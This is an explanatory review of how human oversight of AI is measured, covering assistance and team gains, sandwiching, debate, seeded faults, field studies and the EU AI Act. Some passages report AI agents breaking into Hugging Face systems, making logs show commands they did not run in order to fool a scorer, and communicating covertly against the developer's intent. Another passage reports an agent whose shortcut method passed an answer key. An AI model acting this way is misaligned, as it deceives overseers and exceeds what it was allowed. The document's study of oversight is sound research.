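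Which gain matters depends on the decision the result will inform. If the law requires a person to decide, the machine alone isn't an option, so the assistance gain is the useful figure. A company considering removing its reviewers needs to know the team gain.

Team gain is also biased downward, because it compares the team with the higher of the person's and the machine's measured scores. Suppose the person, the machine and the team are all right 70% of the time, and the measured scores for the person and the machine each have a standard error of 3 points. The higher of those two scores will average 71.7%, so the team will seem to lose 1.7 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the items to decide whether the person or the machine is better, and the other half to measure the gain.

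### Checking court files in ten minutes

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) made all four comparisons in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment lets a creditor win because the defendant never responded. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 debt cases, with up to ten minutes per case. In half of the reviews, the student had an AI tool that recommended a decision on each requirement and quoted the evidence. The answer key was the majority view of three trained annotators.

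The assistance gain averaged 5.3 percentage points, and students with the tool were also 26% faster. The team gain was much smaller, between 1 and 3 points on six of the seven requirements and about −2 on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. Four of the requirements are shown here, with a last column calculated from the number of faulty cases:

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI | Accepting every case |
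|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Most cases were sound, so someone who accepted every case unread would have been more accurate than the unaided students on all four requirements. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of protection here. On the last requirement, the AI barely changed the students' accuracy, but the share of faulty requests they caught rose from 61% to 94% (from 11 to 17 out of 18), while the share of sound requests they accepted fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. Reporting only accuracy would have made the tool look almost useless on the requirement where it probably helped most. It is better to calculate both gains separately for hits and false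 alarms.

### Video search with and without the person

In an early video search comparison in 2013, Schoeffmann and colleagues had 16 people repeat the experts' tasks with an ordinary video player. These people scored slightly higher than the experts, but the two groups differed in too many ways for us to call that a negative assistance gain.

The other results show more clearly what the tools and the people contributed. In successful searches, people with the plain player took 57.9 seconds on average and the experts took 40.5. But the experts failed in 8 of 50 attempts (16%), while people with the plain player failed in 15, or about 9% of theirs. The paper also gives a success rate of 96.7% for the plain player, which doesn't match its count of failures.

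Most people with the plain player worked through the video from start to finish. On eight of the ten tasks, they took about 1.4 seconds longer for each minute between the start of the video and the clip. The experts' times showed no such pattern, so the tools did spare them that search. People with the plain player also used what they knew about television. When the clip showed a football match, several skipped the first half of the programme because they expected sport near the end. This works in a one-hour recording when the searcher knows which recording to open, but it would not work in an archive of a thousand hours.

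A 2025 challenge was designed to compare people and machines on an archive of that size. It had two tracks, both using 7,475 videos (Rossetto, Awad and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the 1st International Workshop on Interactive Video Search and Exploration*). In the automatic track, teams received the tasks in advance and their software had to solve them without human intervention. In the interactive track, people and software worked together live, with five minutes per task.

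In the automatic track, two of the five teams found all ten known items and usually ranked the right one first. A human could not have increased the number found, so those tasks were too easy to show a positive team gain. The question-answering tasks left more room for improvement. Three teams answered seven of the ten questions, and nobody answered the other three. One asked for a radio station's call sign. All the programs found the right video, and some produced a transcript containing the call sign, but none gave it as the answer. Another asked where a small flag came from. Some programs described its colours but could not identify it. The third asked for the number of aerial shots in a video, and every program counted far too few.

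A person would probably need only seconds to read out the call sign once the software had found the video. Counting aerial shots could take longer than five minutes, since some videos last half an hour. These are guesses, because Rossetto and colleagues published the overview before the interactive session. The clearest evidence of where people still helped comes from the underwater and surgical searches, in which Jäckl and colleagues' agents did far worse than the human experts.

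### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers put the resulting 370 comparisons on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

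The average assistance gain was 0.64. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The average team gain was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, then, AI helped people, but the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

The average team gain was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who create something can leave the routine parts to the AI, while in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Approving a command or accepting a finished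 answer is a decision task, so the −0.27 figure is more relevant to oversight.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. The average team gain was 0.46 when people were better alone and −0.54 when the AI was. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and this arrangement has tended to lower accuracy on such tasks.

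These averages are a poor guide to any particular tool, because the results varied enormously. They also come mostly from studies of older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern. The assistance gain was 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers. Only 171 of those comparisons included the AI alone, and their average team gain was −0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

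Many of these experiments may have given people little chance to learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Team gain tended to be higher in studies where people learned afterwards whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with a positive team gain when people also received this feedback, and with a negative one when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. If it is, training overseers with feedback may help them more than giving them longer explanations.

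### Sandwiching

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves seem to have no such person. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check how well the non-experts did only at the end.

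Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using existing answer keys in place of live experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so even competent readers were in the position of non-experts. They could chat freely with the model, which had the whole story.

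Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the model, then another 100 without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the reading task, the assistance gain was 28 points. The team gain was about 10 points on both tasks, but it would have been about 18 if the researchers had only asked the model directly. In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and the researchers kept the version that another model rated highest. A weak machine-alone condition could therefore have made the human contribution look almost twice as large.

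The scores exclude one person from each task who did far better than the others without help. On the reading task, this person scored 89% alone, which the researchers attributed to unusual speed-reading ability. Excluding these people fits the aim of testing non-experts, but it makes the tool look more helpful. With the speed-reader included, the average for people alone rises to about 57%, and the gain from assistance would be at most 25 points, even if that person had answered every question correctly with the model.

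Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if the right answers were unknown. They found little sign that participants improved as they went along. With only four people per task and a model much weaker than today's, the experiment is mainly useful for showing that the method works.

### Judges who hear both sides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognise it when the opposing AI pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

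*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates failed to make judges more accurate on the story questions that Bowman and colleagues used. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But in a 2024 study without hidden information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

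More recent experiments have used questions on which people already hold firm beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

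Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

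The rise after a debate was significant (p = 0.028), but final accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started about 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups' final scores were not significantly different (p of about 0.24).

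Combining several people's answers seems to have helped. When the researchers grouped the participants and gave more weight to confident answers, the groups' scores rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

These experiments also show why a machine-alone condition matters. Five commercial AI models that served as judges were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. People were right 58% of the time after reading one, so the assistance gain was positive but the team gain was strongly negative. The comparison is unfair to the people because the researchers had made sure that half of them started out wrong, but that alone does not easily explain a gap of at least 27 points.

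Debate also helped some of the AI judges and harmed others. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, using AI judges that see a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it.

Bowman and colleagues cite 2022 work on self-critique by Saunders and colleagues as earlier evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks. An experiment that gives people a model's critiques should also score the critic alone. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of faulty programs and 30% of sound ones. Reviewers who believe every objection will have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the critic. They improve on the critic only if they can tell its false objections from its true ones.

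### When help removes the person's own judgement

The largest recent test on oversight tasks suggests that help can make people repeat the machine's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. They used the majority answer of three people on each item and tested two kinds of help. One showed three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The other used the model Gemini to divide the task into parts and fill in those where its confidence was high.

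| Kind of help | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Assistance gain | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | −0.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% | +2.0 points | +1.1 points |

People and AI had similar scores but made different mistakes. Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would raise accuracy to 78%. Doing the same with Sonnet and Gemini would give only about 75%, so people could add more to Sonnet's accuracy than a second model could.

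Most of this advantage depended on people judging for themselves. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they saw the three possible answers. Dividing the task into parts led to a similar fall on the items Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose. People caught 89.7% of the unsafe detailed agent plans without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

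Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The results are still a good reason to report how often people correct the machine, alongside the two gains. A tool that raises accuracy by two points while people stop noticing the machine's worst errors may be a bad choice for oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes how hard it is to help human judges who can already see the output of an AI that is usually right.

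The researchers also kept people's answers separate and had software choose between the person's answer and the machine's, mostly according to how confident each was. Across 260 combinations, even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the machine. Keeping the answers separate preserves people's corrections, but the researchers found no reliable way to recognise them.

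### Whether a lack of time resembles a lack of understanding

The main objection to timed experiments like Bowman's is that someone who lacks time doesn't necessarily lack understanding. Participants in the reading task often asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the story. That worked because they could follow the story and only needed to find the right page. Finding the right page doesn't help someone who can't follow a mathematical proof. Success under a time limit may therefore show that people can check work they could have done themselves, without showing whether they can check work they could never follow.

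The debate experiments give this objection some support. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but not consistently when the judge had the same information and was less capable. The judges in the second case were AI models, so people might do better. The exam questions in Bowman's experiment are some evidence against the objection, because the participants lacked knowledge rather than time and the teams still gained about 10 points. But the participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, because they didn't know enough to check them.

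The best defense of a time limit is that researchers can still check the answer. Anyone with half an hour can read the story and confirm the answer key. If nobody could ever follow the work, researchers couldn't score the overseer's judgments. Lack of time is also a problem in practice. Court attorneys who have four minutes per file understand the law well enough, so a timed test comes close to the difficulty they actually face.

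Researchers can measure how much of the gap with experts is due to the time limit by giving another group the plain tool and as long as they want. If these people come close to the experts, the time limit caused most of the gap. If they stop improving well below the experts, they lack knowledge or skill. A tool that helps only when time is short may be very useful to a busy reviewer, but its developers can't claim that it helps people oversee work beyond their understanding.

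## Whether test results carry over to real oversight

A company that buys a review tool because of a published test assumes that its own staff will do about as well at work as the participants did in the test. Researchers call a test valid if its results justify the conclusions that people draw from them. For tests of oversight, this comes down to four questions:

| Question | Usual term | How a test can go wrong |
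|---|---|---|
| Does the score measure oversight? | Construct validity | The answer key covers only the final result, so operators get no credit for noticing an unsound method |
| Did the tool cause the difference? | Internal validity | The better operators happened to use one of the tools |
| Does the result hold for other people and tasks? | External validity | Crowd workers took the test, but database administrators will use the tool |
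| Does the score predict outcomes in use? | Predictive validity | People with high scores let as many faults through at work as people with low scores |

The final Magentic-UI study used a crossover design, which was a good way to find out whether the interface made a difference. But all 12 participants worked for the same firm, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Predictive validity has the least evidence behind it. None of the experiments described so far followed operators from the test into their jobs. To do that, researchers could test 200 developers, count how many seeded faults each one catches at work over the next six months, and calculate the correlation between the two results. The correlation will probably look weak even if the test is good, because luck affects both results:

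observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the work record)

Reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than luck. Suppose the true correlation between test performance and oversight at work is 0.8, and the test has a reliability of 0.7. The work record might have a reliability of only 0.2, because each developer meets just a few faults in six months. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3, and a company would be wrong to drop the test because of it.

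### From finding a clip to catching a fault

Many of these methods come from video search, where the operator's job is easier than an overseer's. Someone doing a known-item search knows that the clip is in the collection and usually recognises it on sight. An overseer doesn't know whether the agent has made an error, may see one without recognising it, and may be dealing with an agent that conceals its errors.

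A searcher who has found nothing after five minutes knows that the search has failed. An overseer who has found nothing may have checked sound work or missed a fault. If p is the chance that the work contains a fault and h is the operator's hit rate, the chance that a fault remains after the operator finds nothing is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)]

assuming that the operator never rejects sound work. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes contain a fault. If the reviewer catches 60% of faults, a change that passes review still has a 9% chance of being faulty. If the reviewer catches only 14%, the chance is 18%, so the review has achieved almost nothing. The reviewer can't tell these two situations apart from experience, because missed faults go unnoticed in both. A company therefore needs a test to find out how much a clean review is worth, and the test is useful only if its hit rate holds at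 work.

Recognizing an error is also harder than recognizing a scene from a clip the searcher has just watched, because the reviewer has to know what correct work would look like. Faster search or better results won't help a reviewer who is looking at the faulty line and thinks it is fine.

Finally, unlike a video clip that someone is searching for, an agent can alter the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all small in scale. The agents were trying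 to fool an automated scorer, but a human reviewer would have read the same false record. Researchers who test oversight should therefore keep their own log where the agent can't reach it, and build the answer key from that log.

Most of the experimental methods used to study search also work for oversight. They include crossover designs, common baselines, time-to-event curves, and logs that separate what the screen displayed from what the operator noticed. None of these depends on the operator knowing that there is something to find. Researchers only have to add items with nothing wrong with them and treat a wrong approval as final.

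The conclusions about particular tools and users are much less likely to carry over to real oversight. A screen that lets people skim hundreds of images helps someone who will recognise the target, but it may encourage a reviewer to skim past faults. Beginners who can find easy clips with a well-designed tool may still be unable to recognise a dangerous command. Ad-hoc search is somewhat closer to oversight because operators don't know how many matching scenes exist, but they still know what a match looks like.

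Results from search tests are most relevant to oversight after something has gone wrong. For example, a developer who knows that a file has disappeared might look through the trace for the step that deleted it, which is a known-item search.

### Making a test more like work

People who know they are being tested may look harder for faults than they would at work. Researchers can reduce this problem by seeding faults in people's ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these faults "canaries" and suggests that a company could respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or more training. For a fair measurement, operators should agree beforehand to have faults seeded in their work sometime in the coming months, without knowing when. The software also has to stop a seeded command from running if the operator approves it. The paper warns that this is a form of workplace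 surveillance and that companies could use the results to judge employees' performance. People would then have a reason to hunt for the seeded faults instead of the real ones, so it is safer to give managers only group results.

Tests also tend to contain too many faults, because researchers can then measure a hit rate with fewer decisions. To estimate a hit rate near 50% to within five percentage points, they need about 385 decisions on faulty items. If 34% of the items are faulty, as in the scalex.dev game, that takes about 1,130 decisions in total. If 1% are faulty, it takes 38,500. No single person could make that many decisions in a study, but 385 developers could each judge 100 prompts, one of them faulty. Researchers who can't run a study that large could test people at two fault rates, such as 5% and 30%, and report how much the hit rate falls at the lower one. They shouldn't use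 the result to calculate a hit rate for 1%, since people may also inspect each item less thoroughly when faults are that rare.

Most tests are too short to show how people perform after several months. Researchers can spread seeded faults randomly over that time and compare each person's early and late results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share. This is easy to track, but faster reviews could come from either less care or more practice. The paper recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep up their skills. Researchers could score those sessions to find out whether the skills are declining.

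Participants usually lose nothing if they miss a fault, and deducting pay for errors may not affect them as real consequences would. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people with grading experience checked the marks an AI system had given to test answers. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students. Another thought extra points did no harm and cared mainly about marks that were too low. Researchers would learn little about how these two people would behave with real students from a test that penalised overly high and overly low marks equally. It is better to test people on their own work, where they already care about the result, and to ask them whom they think an error would hurt.

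The last threat is that the agent changes after the study. Researchers can partly deal with this by reporting a separate hit rate for each type of fault, because a company can then recalculate the overall rate for a new agent:

overall hit rate = sum over all types of (share of faults of that type × hit rate for that type)

The share of faults that operators catch depends on which kinds of fault the agent makes, so it can change when the agent is updated. Suppose operators catch 90% of destructive commands and 30% of silent omissions. If an agent makes equal numbers of both, they catch 60% of its faults. If only one in ten of the next version's faults is a destructive command and the rest are silent omissions, they catch 36%. The new version may still be safer if it makes fewer faults. If the old one made 10 faults in every 1,000 actions and the new one makes two, the number operators miss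 falls from 4 to about 1.3. Companies should therefore look at the number of faults missed as well as the share caught.

This calculation assumes that people will catch each type of fault at the same rate as before, but that rate may change if faults become rarer. It is safest to repeat a small test with every major version of the agent.

### Faults that nobody looks at

In most tests, the operator has a fixed set of items and enough time to look at each one. At work, there may be far more than anyone can read. METR found that about 1,200 agents involved in the July incident had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about one every six seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours. METR's three investigators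 also had roughly 1,300 transcripts to study, most of them very long, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

Noticing that something was wrong was easier than these numbers make it seem. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the agents' message board related to the attack. Anyone who read five at random would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one about the attack, but would first have had to know that the board existed. The volume is a much greater obstacle if only one message in 70,000 reveals the problem, because a random sample of 100 would have a one-in-700 chance of including it.

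A hit rate from a timed test applies only to items that somebody reviews:

share of all faults caught = share of faults in the items reviewed × hit rate on those items

An operator with a hit rate of 90% who reviews a random tenth of an agent's work will catch 9% of its faults. A test with a fixed set of items doesn't measure how people choose what to review, so researchers have to measure that too to predict how many faults people will catch in real use.

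### What field studies reveal

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied people who had to make that choice every week. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each week, the tutors read anonymised conversations and had to write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved in at least five of them.

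The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each was a separate conversation, and all eight tutors reviewed only the required minimum for 12 weeks with no overlap, they reviewed 480 conversations, or 19%. Even if they had caught 70% of the faults in those conversations, they would have caught only about 13% of all faults, assuming faults were equally common in the rest.

Nobody measured how many faults the tutors caught, and doing so would have been hard because the tutors didn't agree on what counted as a fault. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that researchers can't measure how well people detect errors until someone decides how the assistant should behave. This difficulty is easy to overlook in a timed test because the researchers make that decision when they write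 the answer key.

The tutors in the study also lost motivation over time. They found the work repetitive and tiring, and they mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. They often couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect, and the assistant's instructions changed in response to it only once. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, and comments on the tutors' feedback. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. Seven of the eight then gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how clear their goals were and how much feedback they received, but they still doubted that their work mattered.

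These ratings can't show whether oversight improved. The filter let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating, which could leave errors in dull conversations unnoticed. The study also had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks. There was no comparison group, so the ratings might have risen anyway, and the researchers made all the changes at once, so it is hard to say which change raised the ratings.

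Some faults escape a timed test because they don't affect the answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes one from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether agents can do ordinary scientific analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and counted as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had worked.

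In a timed test with the same answer key, rejecting this result would have counted as a false alarm, and accepting it without reading anything would have scored a point. The key covered only whether the number was right, but the scientists also cared whether the method would give the right number next time.

The team's lead researcher described another error that is hard to spot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs normally and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements. The researcher looks for larger mistakes by checking that the lines for the left and right legs alternate, as they should when a fly walks, but the lines may still alternate after a one-frame shift.

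Cases like these are a good source of realistic faults for a test, but they don't show how common such errors are or what share of biologists would catch them. The team was also evaluating the agents, so it probably looked more closely than scientists who only wanted to finish an analysis would.

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* were closer to a timed test, and they show that participants may not do the task researchers intend. Twelve people had 20 minutes to check 82 answers graded by an AI system, or less than 15 seconds for each. The organisers had asked them to oversee the system, but most began to grade every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. One said the format of the answers made them fall back into old habits. They later concluded that it would be better to check only some answers, such as those with no points or full points.

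Much of the slow progress in this session seems to have come from people misunderstanding their role, though researchers scoring it might have blamed the tool or a lack of skill. When the participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that users wouldn't feel they had to grade everything. The workshops examined people's approaches and experiences but didn't measure how many grading errors they found, so it remains unclear whether checking a selection of answers would have worked better.

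### Whether people can keep up with agents

Some researchers think that agents work too fast for human oversight as companies now design it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh think the messages are even harder to follow while the agents are working, because the agents' plans keep changing. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, since people become complacent.

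*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi co-wrote, goes further and claims that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It cites developers who struggle to stay attentive, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The high miss rates in approval tests also fit this view.

The evidence that people can't keep up is stronger than the evidence that their abilities decline. Writing an essay is a different task from checking an agent's work, and developers' reports about their own attention don't show how many faults they miss. To establish a decline, researchers would have to measure the same overseers' hit and false-alarm rates over months.

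Others expect better interfaces, training and work design to restore effective oversight, and some experiments support this view. The interactive graph helped people find more errors in an AI model's reasoning, the court-file tool made law students faster and more accurate, and regular feedback slowed the loss of sensitivity in a vigilance test. But the redesigned Magentic-UI screen didn't help people catch more wrong answers, and made them more confident in the ones they missed.

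*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* disputes the argument that people will adapt to agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. It says that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent needs their permission to act and may be many steps into a plan. It also says that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This concern is reasonable but is still a prediction, and people may learn general habits that remain useful when the agent changes.

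The two sides partly agree. Passi and Singh think oversight can be improved. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority to stop an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having them record their own opinion before they see the agent's. It draws these remedies from research on other kinds of work and doesn't test them on people who oversee agents. Faas and colleagues are more hopeful about interface design, but accept that it can't make up for a missing standard or for feedback that changes nothing.

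The main open question is how much better people can do while agents keep working at full speed. Researchers could test this by varying the display and the agent's pace separately. If a better display raised the hit rate at five actions a minute but not at 50, pace would be the limiting factor, and a company would have to slow the agent down or stop relying on live monitoring.

A company can also avoid the problem of an agent's pace by having people set the agent's limits before it starts. Faas and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and note that researchers have yet to study it empirically. The field's usual methods would suit such a study. Researchers could give operators ten minutes to write an agent's permissions, run the same harmful and harmless actions against each set, and count the hits and false alarms.

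### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. In her talk at the 2025 seminar, summarised by Langer and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The organisation that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

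The Act doesn't require private users to oversee an agent they use at home. Many coding agents used at work probably fall outside Article 14 too, because the Act reserves the high-risk category for uses such as hiring and exam grading, and for certain regulated products.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

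There appears to be no official standard yet for testing whether human oversight works. The Act doesn't say what share of faults an overseer has to catch. In April 2025, Langer, Lazar and Baum described the relevant standards as still in development (*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*). In October 2026, Faas and colleagues still referred to compliance testing as something for the future.

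Langer, Lazar and Baum expect approaches to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well oversight works in a particular setting. Checklists are cheaper, and an auditor can use them without expertise in experiments on people. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes several checks, such as confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time. It also proposes assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which is much harder to establish from documents alone.

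Oversight could pass a checklist that covers only whether people are able to intervene, yet still fail in practice. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment could have refused the dangerous command, but most approved it. Regulators could use checklists for all high-risk systems and also require tests with deliberately planted errors for the systems where a missed error would do the most harm.

Even then, somebody would have to set the pass mark. One of the seminar's working groups concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is enough, because this requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable. A 60% hit rate might be acceptable for an exam-grading system if students can easily appeal, but not for a medical device if a missed fault could kill a patient.
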